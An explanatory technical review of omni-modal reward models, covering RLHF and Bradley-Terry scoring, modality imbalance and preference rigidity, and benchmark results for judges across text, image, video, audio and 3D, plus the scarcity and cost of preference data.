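# Modality imbalance and preference rigidity in omni-modal reward models

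## What a reward model does and the two obstacles

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system in place of people. Its main use is in training. The system being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many researchers also call a reward model a judge.

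The first reward models for language models scored only text. AI systems now also generate speech, video and 3D objects, and their users disagree about what makes an output good. A reward model may be accurate on text but poor on audio, a problem called modality imbalance. (A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video, audio or 3D objects.) It may also apply one built-in standard of quality to every user, which is called preference rigidity. Both faults pass into any system the reward model helps train. An omni-modal reward model, which handles all of these modalities, has to address both.

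### Training from human preferences

The standard method for training with a judge is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They noted that a language model learns to predict the next word of web text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then went through three steps.

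1. **Collect preference pairs.** A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so a single ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The set covered some 33,000 prompts.
2. **Fit a judge.** The team took a language model, removed the last layer, which picks the next word, and had the model output a single number instead. They then trained it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.
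3. **Train the policy against the judge.** The policy answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the judge scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring answers. This set carried no human labels.

Since nobody labels the answers in the third step, the policy moves toward whatever the judge rewards, sensible or not. The usual safeguard is a penalty for straying from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the objective, in slightly different notation, as

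$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A small $\beta$ leaves the policy freer to chase the score.

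The method worked well on text. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training has since grown more complicated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes leading models of 2026 as products of many training rounds. For mathematics, developers now often replace the judge with an automatic check of the answer. They still use learned judges where no such check exists, as with most questions about the quality of pictures and sound, such as whether a video of a dog looks natural.

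### The Bradley-Terry formula

Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly every judge of this type uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that item A beats item B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

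$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose the judge gives one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37 \approx 0.73$, or a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted rewards to people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behavior, compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins.

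To fit the judge, developers minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. In the example above the loss is 0.31 if the labeller did prefer the first response, and 1.31 if the labeller preferred the second. Each training step changes the judge's parameters so as to widen gaps that point the right way and to close or reverse those that point the wrong way.

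The loss uses which response the labeller preferred, but not why. The score $r(x,y)$ doesn't depend on who is asking, so two users who send the same prompt get the same ranking, and training blends labels from people with different tastes into one number. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Even within that group, two labellers agreed only 73% of the time. A judge trained on some of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72% accuracy and other labellers' choices with 70%. The small drop suggests that the judge generalises across one company's contractors, who worked from shared instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that it would generalise to the public.

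### Kinds of judge

A scalar judge (some papers say "discriminative") outputs one number per response. A generative judge writes an assessment and then gives a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists hybrids that produce both a number and a critique. Scalar judges need little computation and work directly with reinforcement learning, which uses a numeric reward. They can also be fast. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter scalar judge for images and video that scores up to four responses in a single pass. The paper reports the best accuracy on six benchmarks, but lists the judge's inability to explain its scores as a limitation. A written assessment takes more computation, but a developer can read it to check whether the judge looked at the right thing.

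Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at once. Pointwise judging scores each response alone, and pairwise judging compares two directly. This is separate from the form of the output. A Bradley-Terry judge is trained on pairs but scores each response alone. VideoScore, a judge for generated video, rates each clip from 1 to 4 on five qualities, such as visual quality and temporal consistency. To get a preference from it, users compare the two clips' average scores, according to *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026). UnifiedReward, a judge for images and video, supports both pointwise and pairwise judging.

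General-purpose models used as judges do much better when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models both ways on its own benchmark, and all six did worse with separate scoring, by 18 to 29 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 71.6% to 53.3%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the likely reason for it still applies. It is easier to say which of two recordings is clearer than to give each a mark on an undefined scale.

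### The two obstacles

The two terms, as used here, come from *Omni-Reward*, a paper that appeared in October 2025 and was an oral at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The paper uses "modality imbalance" to mean that most reward models concentrate on text and images and offer limited support for video, audio and other media. Suppose someone asks a sound generator for a woman speaking, followed by a dog that barks and whimpers, and gets two clips. The woman's words are clearer in one clip, while the voice and the dog are easier to tell apart in the other. A reward model trained only on text and images has no reliable basis for ranking the clips, so it can't give a developer a useful score for training the generator.

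Preference rigidity, as the same paper describes it, arises when a judge trained on fixed binary pairs learns a single, unstated notion of preference and so cannot reflect the variety of what individuals want. For example, one response to a question about what "superposition" means in physics describes linear combinations of eigenstates and a wave function, while another compares it to a coin spinning in the air. A researcher wants the first and a newcomer wants the second. Jin and colleagues write each preference as a criterion, a sentence in ordinary language that defines what counts as better in this case, and the correct ranking flips with the criterion. A judge that gives each response only one score cannot rank the two correctly for both people.

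The term "modality imbalance" has an older and wider use, which can confuse anyone who searches for it. In research on multimodal learning, it usually describes a fault inside a single model that takes several inputs. *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2025) defines it as one modality dominating the learning process while others remain underused. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) demonstrates it on CREMA-D, a dataset with sound and video, by comparing how each input performs inside a joint model and in a model trained on that input alone. Both inputs did worse in the joint model, and video, the weaker one, lost more. The stronger input contributes most of the output early in training, which leaves the weaker one little chance to improve. Many remedies rebalance training so that the weaker input can catch up. Work on this fault continues, and *MSCR* (2026) is a recent example.

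Judges can have this fault too. A judge may receive a picture and a caption but base its verdict on the caption. Below, "text shortcut" refers to this fault, and "modality imbalance" refers only to the uneven support that Jin and colleagues describe. There is good reason to expect text shortcuts. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) reviews studies that gave models conflicting pictures and text, or traced the bias inside the model, and finds that they agree that vision-language models rely too heavily on text. It adds that nearly all of this research covers only text and images.

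### From text judges to any-to-any alignment

The concern grew as reward models spread from text to generated images, with ImageReward and PickScore among those released in 2023, and then to generated video, with models such as VideoScore and VideoReward. UnifiedReward, in 2025, was the first to cover both understanding tasks, where a model answers in text about some input, and generation tasks, where it produces an image or video. *VA-Judger* (2026) points out that two broader models, IXC-2.5-Reward and a later version of UnifiedReward, never trained on comparisons of video with its soundtrack, so they were not trained to check whether sound and picture match, such as whether a bark comes when the dog opens its mouth. *MSRL* (2026) still treats the shortage of multimodal preference data as a bottleneck, and starts its training on about a million text examples instead.

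*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to tune models on human preferences across text, image, audio and video together. Jin and colleagues credit it with the idea of any-to-any alignment, which covers models that take in and produce any medium. The dataset holds 200,000 items over eight tasks, with responses from 27 models. Its annotation rules separate criteria that apply to every medium, such as following the prompt, from criteria specific to one medium, such as consistency over time and natural motion for video.

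While building it, the team noticed that annotators agreed less when the material included more than text. They had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of responses from each task, first by labeling which response was better and then by giving language feedback, a written critique of each response with suggestions for improving it.

| Task | Agreement, plain labels | Agreement, with language feedback |
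|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and image to text | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text to image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Text and video to text | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text to video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text to audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Annotators clearly agreed less on the other seven tasks than on text, but the differences among those seven are unclear because the margins on the binary labels run from about 5 to 8 points. The figures also don't show why people disagreed. Ji and colleagues blame the binary label, which cannot record that one clip has the better sound and the other the better timing. Alternatively, the paired responses may have been closer in quality, or critiques written against a common standard may pull annotators toward the same answer. Still, language feedback added 5 to 8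 points on every task that involved another medium and less than one point on pure text, which fits the explanation that a binary choice loses more information when there are more qualities to weigh.

They then used the feedback to train a model to write critiques. The policy revised its own responses using these critiques, and the original and revised responses became new preference pairs. The main reported result is an average gain 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF. This ratio needs careful interpretation, because a ratio of gains becomes very large when the first gain is close to zero. On a video question-answering benchmark, direct preference optimisation (DPO, a method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate judge) raised the score from 3.01 to 3.03, while the version with feedback raised it to 3.29. The second gain is fourteen times the first but still only 0.28 of a point.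 The version with feedback does better fairly consistently across tasks, which is stronger evidence than the size of the ratio.

This work is also the best argument for treating the two obstacles together, even though they have different causes and could be addressed separately, by gathering more audio comparisons for the first and letting users state their wishes for the second. What counts as good depends on both the medium and the user. Jin and colleagues give the example of a request for a video of a cute dog playing with a ball. One person cares whether the dog's contact with the ball looks physically real, another whether the dog wags its tail and seems happy. A judge built by adding plain video pairs to a text judge would learn from labels on which people agree about 61% of the time, and would still give both users the same ranking. A judge that accepts written criteria but has seen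 only text could read either request but could not check the video against it. The critiques in *Align Anything* do not solve this problem, because they assess each response by criteria that depend on the medium but are the same for every user.

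## How unevenly judges perform across text, image, video, audio and 3D

Measuring modality imbalance requires testing the same judges on comparable tasks in every medium, and few benchmarks allow this. Jin and colleagues listed twelve earlier benchmarks for reward models, and only one, the *Align Anything* data, had an audio task. They therefore built Omni-RewardBench, which covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

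The tested judges, nearly all of them models from 2024 and early 2025, did well on text and moderately well on everything visual, including 3D. They did little better than guessing on generated sound.

### What Omni-RewardBench contains

The benchmark has 3,725 items across nine tasks. In four tasks, the judge compares text answers, either to a text-only question or to a question about an image, a video or a sound clip. In the other five, it compares generated images, edited images, videos, sound clips or 3D objects. Each item has a prompt, two responses, a criterion and a label showing which response better meets the criterion or that they tie. The judge receives everything except the label and has to predict it.

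In one example, an image editor must replace the coffee in a photograph with beer. Of two edits, the second is better at leaving the small cake in the corner unchanged, while the first is better at clearly showing a cup of beer where the coffee was, so the winner depends on which criterion the judge is given.

Three PhD students in computer science, all authors of the paper, wrote the criteria and labelled the items. They threw out 38% of the samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because they could not agree on the label. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

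Three people from one field are a narrow base for a benchmark about the variety of human preferences. Jin and colleagues answer that an explicit criterion leaves little room for personal or cultural taste. That is a fair reply for a criterion such as the unchanged cake, but less convincing for one such as whether a dog looks playful. A second limitation is that annotators, following the guidelines, studied both responses before writing criteria for comparing them. A real user states a wish before seeing any output, and that wish may not match any obvious difference between the two responses.

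The benchmark also has fewer than 3,725 independent comparisons, because the annotators wrote several criteria for most pairs of responses. The text-to-image task has 509 items and an average of 7.6 criteria per pair, which implies about 67 distinct pairs of images. Text-to-audio has 411 items and an average of three criteria per pair, or about 137 pairs of clips. A judge that misreads one pair can get several items wrong, so the true margins of error are wider than the item counts alone would give.

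### Results by task

Jin and colleagues scored every judge in two ways. Without ties, they dropped the items labelled as ties and had the judge pick one of the two responses, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. With ties, they kept all the items and allowed "tie" as a third answer, so guessing gives about 33%. The table shows percent accuracy for six of the judges, first without ties and then with ties. They used the audio version of GPT-4o for the two audio tasks.

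| Task (items) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | UnifiedReward 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text (417) | 86.9 / 78.2 | 85.3 / 74.1 | 88.3 / 76.7 | 88.3 / 77.2 | 82.8 / 65.7 | 67.8 / 59.5 |
| Text and image to text (528) | 75.6 / 61.7 | 67.9 / 54.9 | 76.3 / 61.6 | 75.6 / 61.2 | 68.1 / 55.1 | 67.4 / 54.2 |
| Text and video to text (443) | 77.1 / 69.3 | 75.3 / 60.5 | 78.7 / 67.0 | 78.2 / 67.0 | 78.2 / 56.7 | 78.7 / 69.3 |
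| Text and audio to text (357) | 71.0 / 62.8 | 68.0 / 61.9 | – | – | 63.8 / 59.7 | – |
| Text to image (509) | 69.6 / 59.3 | 70.5 / 62.3 | 70.8 / 61.7 | 68.5 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 56.0 | 67.6 / 58.4 |
| Text to video (529) | 73.2 / 65.0 | 74.3 / 67.5 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 71.0 / 61.4 | 63.1 / 50.9 | 79.0 / 69.6 |
| Text to audio (411) | 53.3 / 44.5 | 60.9 / 31.9 | – | – | 50.8 / 32.6 | – |
| Text to 3D (302) | 77.7 / 70.9 | 79.2 / 68.5 | 77.7 / 68.5 | 73.9 / 63.9 | 56.4 / 43.7 | 70.5 / 61.6 |
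| Image editing (229) | 73.9 / 69.9 | 72.0 / 65.5 | 72.5 / 65.9 | 71.5 / 65.9 | 54.1 / 43.2 | 50.7 / 45.4 |

The paper singles out text-to-audio, text-to-3D and image editing as the weak tasks. This is plainly right for audio but doubtful for 3D, where all the judges together average 63.54% without ties, about one point below the 64.61% for ordinary text-to-image. The six proprietary models did better on 3D objects (76.2% on average) than on images (70.0%), and slightly better on edited images (71.8%) than on newly generated ones. The low averages for 3D and editing come mainly from small open models.

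The judges may have scored well on 3D partly because they saw pictures of each object from several angles, which makes the task a kind of image comparison. Text is well ahead of everything else, at 86.0% for the same six proprietary models. Scores on the visual tasks are fairly close together, so they don't show that judges handle generated images well and 3D objects poorly.

A few scores are well below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 12.08% on image editing without ties, where random guessing would score about 50%. A model that couldn't tell two edits apart would also score near 50%, so it more likely failed to return a usable verdict or followed a fixed rule that happened to be wrong. Such scores lower the task average but are weak evidence of how hard edited images are to judge.

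### Averages over different tasks and different judges

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of the general-purpose models, at 66.54% with ties. Jin and colleagues computed each overall score by averaging only the tasks that a model supports, so Claude's figure covers seven tasks, while GPT-4o's 64.62% covers nine, including its 44.53% on generated sound. On the seven tasks that both models took, GPT-4o leads with an average of 67.76%. Without ties, Claude leads again, at 76.66% to GPT-4o's 76.28%, so it is fair to call them level. This way of averaging gives a model a higher overall score simply because it cannot take audio, which hides the imbalance that the benchmark is meant to expose.

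The task averages are also hard to compare. Most cover 35 judges, but only six of those could take audio, so the text-to-audio average of 34.75% (52.57% without ties) comes from six models. The paper reports that performance varies by up to 28.37 points between tasks. Its printed averages give a larger difference of 32.57 points, between 67.32% for text and 34.75% for generated audio, but neither difference is a like-for-like comparison.

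A cleaner comparison uses only the six judges tested on all nine tasks. Without ties, they averaged 82.3% on text, between 61.9% and 65.9% on the four visual generation tasks, and 52.6% on generated audio. The gap between text and generated audio was about 30 points without ties and about 36 points with them.

Even the 52.6% is uncertain. For one judge on 396 untied items, chance alone can move the score by about 5 points either way, and by more because some items share clips. Of the six judges, only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 60.86%, scored clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored below it, at 40.66%.

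### How tie scoring changes the audio result

Allowing ties lowered the six judges' average text-to-audio score from 52.57% to 34.75%, although only 15 of the 411 items are labeled as ties. If the judges had missed all 15 ties and otherwise given the same answers as before, their average would have fallen only to about 50.7%. Most of the drop must therefore come from items where the annotators chose a winner and the judge did not choose the same one. MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small open model, fell from 54.80% to 21.90%.

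The most likely explanation is that these judges answered "tie" very often, despite instructions in the prompt to avoid ties and be as decisive as possible. This is a different failure from picking at random among three answers, which a score near 33% would suggest at first.

Scalar judges output only numbers, so they cannot declare a tie directly. Jin and colleagues therefore counted a tie whenever the two scores differed by less than a threshold, which they chose to maximize accuracy on the benchmark itself. This fits one parameter to the test answers. It also protects scalar judges from declaring too many ties, the mistake that greatly lowered the generative judges' accuracy, because setting the threshold to zero rules out ties.

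The effect appears in the paper's own scalar judge, which scored 66.41% on generated audio without ties and 63.99% with them. These scores match exactly 263 correct answers out of 396 and 411 items respectively, as if the judge had never declared a tie. It leads the best of the other judges by 19 points with ties and by less than 6 without. The scores without ties are safer for comparing the two kinds of judge.

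### Whether skill in one medium carries over to another

If judges that do well on images also do well on audio, a developer could choose a judge from image tests alone. Jin and colleagues checked whether judges that do well on one task also do well on others by correlating their scores on each pair of tasks. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the scores on two tasks rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

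Correlations were high, between 0.81 and 0.91, among the tasks with text answers, whether the question involved text alone, an image or a video. They were more mixed among the four visual generation tasks. The paper describes these correlations as mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, but the six values range from 0.45 (videos and edited images) to 0.85 (images and 3D objects). Correlations between the two groups were weak. For example, judging text and judging generated video correlated at only 0.09.

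Audio fits neither group. Scores on generated sound were almost uncorrelated with scores on generated video (0.04), 3D objects (0.06) and edited images (0.00), and had a slightly negative correlation with scores on images (−0.20). The correlation was negative even with the other audio task (−0.19), in which the judge compares text answers about a sound clip. Scores on generated sound correlated most strongly with scores on plain text (0.73).

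These correlations come from only six judges, too few to support a theory. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the audio correlations does. They also use the scores with ties, which for audio depend heavily on how often a judge said "tie". They give no evidence that a good judge of images will be a good judge of sound, so a developer who needs an audio judge has to test it on audio.

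The audio and 3D results are also limited because few models generated the responses. All the generated sound comes from one model, Tango, and all the 3D objects come from one version of MVDream, while the images come from 27 generators and the videos from eight. For text answers about audio, the body of the paper mentions four models but its statistics table lists two, one of which (Gemini 2.0 Flash) also served as a judge.

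Two outputs from the same generator tend to share strengths and faults, which may make them harder to rank. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) found that, for text and images, judges agreed with people up to 12 points more often when the two responses came from different models. Pairing outputs from the same generator may therefore explain part of the audio gap. It can hardly explain all of it, because the 3D task has the same design and the stronger judges did well on it.

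### Earlier benchmarks of answers about images

Two older benchmarks test judges only on text answers about images, but in more detail. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs in three groups, which Wu lists as general instructions, detection of hallucinations (claims the image does not support) and reasoning. Its users report two averages. *BaseReward* (2025) explains that overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy averages the group scores so that a large group does not dominate.

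A judge's overall accuracy and macro score can differ widely. Jin and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 65.8% for both GPT-4o and the specialised judge IXC-2.5-Reward, but macro scores of 62.4% and 70.0%, respectively. IXC-2.5-Reward is much better on general instructions (84.7% against 49.1%) and worse on the other two groups. Jin and colleagues' own scalar judge scores 76.3% overall in both versions of their paper, but its macro score is 78.7% in the October 2025 version and 66.8% in the conference version, because two of the three group scores changed.

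Rankings on VL-RewardBench and Omni-RewardBench agree only loosely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at or near the top of Omni-RewardBench, scored 55.3% on VL-RewardBench, ten points below GPT-4o. Across ten models tested on both, the rankings had a correlation of 0.46. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Omni-RewardBench's additional media and written criteria test something new. That is plausible, although a correlation from ten models is imprecise.

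The first *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is larger, with 5,211 expert-annotated items, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. They cover six areas: general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about the content of an image. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%, and most models did poorly on reasoning and safety.

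In the breakdown of this benchmark that Jin and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o scored 87.2% on questions about image content and 58.8% on toxicity. Both belong to the same task type, with image input and text output, yet the difference of more than 28 points is about as large as the gap they report between media. The subject of a comparison can therefore matter as much as its medium, and a gap between two media may partly reflect different mixes of easy and hard questions.

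### Harder comparisons of text and images

The judges in Omni-RewardBench are now old, as are many of the generators whose outputs they compared. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests newer judges on newer outputs, though only for text and images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing one to three images, producing a mixed sequence of text and images (such as an illustrated guide), and reasoning about images. The responses come from 23 models and agents.

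For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues built the pairs in stages.

1. Nine AI judges compared each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. The team dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of these verdicts agreed.
2. Three professional annotators, who did not know which model had produced which response, rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale.
3. The team dropped pairs on which the annotators' ratings lay far apart, pairs with an average rating near the middle of the scale, and pairs with a tied vote. About half survived.

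The reasoning task works differently because its questions have correct answers. The preferred response has a correct answer and reasoning in which all three annotators found no major error. The rejected response has either a wrong answer or a correct one that all three thought was reached by bad reasoning. In all four tasks, each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge that always favours the first response is right only half the time.

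| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.3% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, scored between 74% and 80% across tasks, with 74.4% on text-to-image. On the same image pairs, the best score rose 14 points from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro. The newer models also perform more evenly across tasks. GPT-4o's scores on its best and worst tasks differ by 13 points, while GPT-5's differ by only 4.

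Specialised judges did badly. ImageReward, a 2023 judge trained on human choices between generated images, got 54.0% on text-to-image, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 60.3% here, down from 69.6% on the untied image items of Omni-RewardBench. The two tests differ in several ways, including the use of written criteria, so the drop has no single cause. Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest multimodal models. A judge's accuracy therefore falls as generators improve and the differences between their outputs become finer.

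The selection of pairs widens the gap between people and AI judges. The annotators agreed with each other on about 95% of the retained pairs in the three generation tasks, but the team had already removed pairs on which people disagreed or hesitated. The team had also removed pairs that were easy for AI judges, using nine judges that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On an ordinary sample of image pairs, people would agree less often and judges would probably score higher.

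Scores also vary with the type of content. The supplement to the conference version, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), breaks down the image scores by the source of the prompts. Judges scored between 47% and 66% on prompts from the WISE set and up to 78.5% on prompts from RealUnify. In the reasoning task, judges were strongly biased toward responses that contained images. They were 28 to 49 points more accurate when people preferred the response with images than when people preferred the text-only one.

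### How large the gap is with models of 2026

The newest image scores suggest steady but incomplete progress. *RubricRM* (August 2026) reports 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the text-to-image pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Gemini 3 Pro had earlier received the same score, so the figure may have been copied rather than newly measured. On GenAI-Bench, an older test of generated images, *RubricRM* reports 73.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

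Image editing allows a better comparison of old and new models, because *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) lists both on one test.

| Judge | Following the instruction | Visual consistency | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

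The average score rose 17 points from one generation of Gemma to the next, but scores still differ widely between columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at judging which edit follows the instruction but much weaker at judging which one looks better, so an average of 0.74 would mislead a developer who wanted a judge mainly for visual quality.

For video, the best recent evidence concerns very long recordings. The videos in Omni-RewardBench's question-answering task average only three and a half minutes. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, September 2026) collected about 100 hours of video in each of seven domains, such as documentaries and drama. An AI model wrote questions that require evidence from two distant moments, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. The wrong answers contain only visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture, so a judge cannot find them by reading the transcript.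 The final benchmark has 630 pairs of answers.

The best of 17 judges chose correctly 75.4% of the time, while human annotators agreed with the intended answer on 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs. Small models scored near chance, and judges fine-tuned on short videos scored at or below chance. Weaker judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reversed their verdict on about half of the pairs when the two answers were swapped, so position decided many of their choices. Accuracy fell steadily as the collection grew from one hour to 100 hours.

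These figures provide little evidence about short clips, since no judge could process a whole collection and each worked from 128 selected frames. Islam and Song also kept only pairs that at least one of two weaker judges got wrong, which makes the test harder than a random sample. Still, the results show that a judge that performs acceptably on clips of a few minutes can fail on longer material in the same medium.

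The most recent test for audio is *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Jin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. It covers text, audio and vision. The team ran more than 20 models on it and concluded that current omni-modal models fall short as reward models. Common failures included misperceiving the input, letting one medium dominate the verdict and failing to combine evidence from several media.

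That conclusion suggests that newer models have not closed the gap, but it doesn't show how wide the gap now is for generated sound. The 52.57% figure is based on six models from 2024 and early 2025. Judges of images have improved by 14 points since GPT-4o, and judges of sound may have improved too, so the old figure is a poor guide to current models. A developer who wants to train a sound generator against a judge in late 2026 would have to measure the judge's accuracy first, preferably by making it choose between two clips at a time, with clips drawn from several generators.

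## Why a judge fails in a medium: missing data, reduced inputs and text shortcuts

A judge can score poorly in a medium, as described above, because it was trained on too few human comparisons in that medium, receives only a reduced version of each output, or ignores some of what it receives. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### How much preference data exists for each medium

The largest public collections of human preferences cover text and generated images. The pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences set come from votes on Reddit replies, and those in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set come from paid crowdworkers. Pick-a-Pic records which of two generated images users of a web app preferred, and Human Preference Dataset v2 holds the choices of hired annotators. For VideoReward, annotators compared generated videos. In 2024, Google's MusicRL project collected choices from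 users of its music generator, and the DreamReward project collected comparisons of 3D objects.

Speech researchers have usually asked listeners to rate one recording at a time from 1 to 5, then averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score. *AudioJudge* (2025) uses pairs derived from two datasets of these ratings, SOMOS for synthetic English speech and TMHINT-Q for noisy Mandarin. For other sounds, *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports choices between two captions of the same recording.

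| Medium | Collection | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 pairs |
| Text | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | about 170,000 pairs |
| Images | Human Preference Dataset v2 | 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs |
| Images | Pick-a-Pic | over 500,000 choices |
| Music | MusicRL | 300,000 pairs |
| Video | VideoReward training set | about 182,000 pairs |
| 3D objects | DreamReward | about 25,000 pairs |
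| Speech | Pairs derived from TMHINT-Q | 6,475 pairs |
| Speech | Pairs derived from SOMOS | 593 pairs |
| Captions of sounds | Three sets combined | 7,452 pairs |

These counts are only a rough guide. The SOMOS figure is low partly because it includes only pairs whose average ratings differ by more than one point. Google gathered the music comparisons from users of its own generator, a source that few other developers have. The caption pairs show which sentence describes a recording better, so a judge can't learn from them which of two generated clips sounds better.

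The supply of preference data also depends on the task. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* that public preference data is mostly text, with few image examples and very few video ones. They were building a judge of text answers about images and video, whereas the large image sets in the table compare generated pictures. They filled the gap with existing training examples, using the reference answers as the preferred responses. Their own model wrote alternatives, and for general questions and documents GPT-4o picked the ones worse than the reference. On those examples, the judge, IXC-2.5-Reward, therefore learned GPT-4o's preferences more than people's.

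Turning old speech ratings into pairs is another way to get more data. *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) does this because comparisons of speech are scarce. Its method uses speech recognition to find and pair recordings with the same words, or pairs one recording from each of two speech generators. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) forms pairs only within a dataset, which is sensible because a 4.0 in one listening test may not mean the same as a 4.0 in another. These pairs can train a judge to detect noise or a robotic voice, but they can't show whether a listener would choose the warmer voice or the clearer one, because the average rating combines both qualities.

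### Why sound, video and 3D objects cost more to label

An annotator can compare two pictures at a glance, but two ten-second clips take at least twenty seconds to play, and often longer because people replay them. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators rating 20 spoken responses to each prompt for correctness, prosody (rhythm and intonation) and naturalness. At ten seconds per response, one prompt takes over three minutes of listening. With a 3D object, the annotator has to turn it around to check the back and underside.

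*UniSRM* (2026), which presents a speech judge, reports a price of about 1.05 yuan (roughly 15 US cents) per comparison of two recordings. Much longer material costs far more. Islam and Song paid about $4.70 per pair to have people check answers about their 100-hour video collections. The two jobs differ in more than length, so the thirtyfold difference only illustrates the effect of length on cost.

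High costs lead developers to use AI labels or smaller samples. In *UniSRM*, Gemini labelled the pairs, and people checked only those used for the test and for reinforcement learning. The team kept a checked pair only if most annotators agreed with Gemini. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes every case in which people consistently disagree with Gemini, so the test can't reveal that kind of error. *AudioJudge* used only 200 pairs from each speech collection because trying many prompts was expensive.

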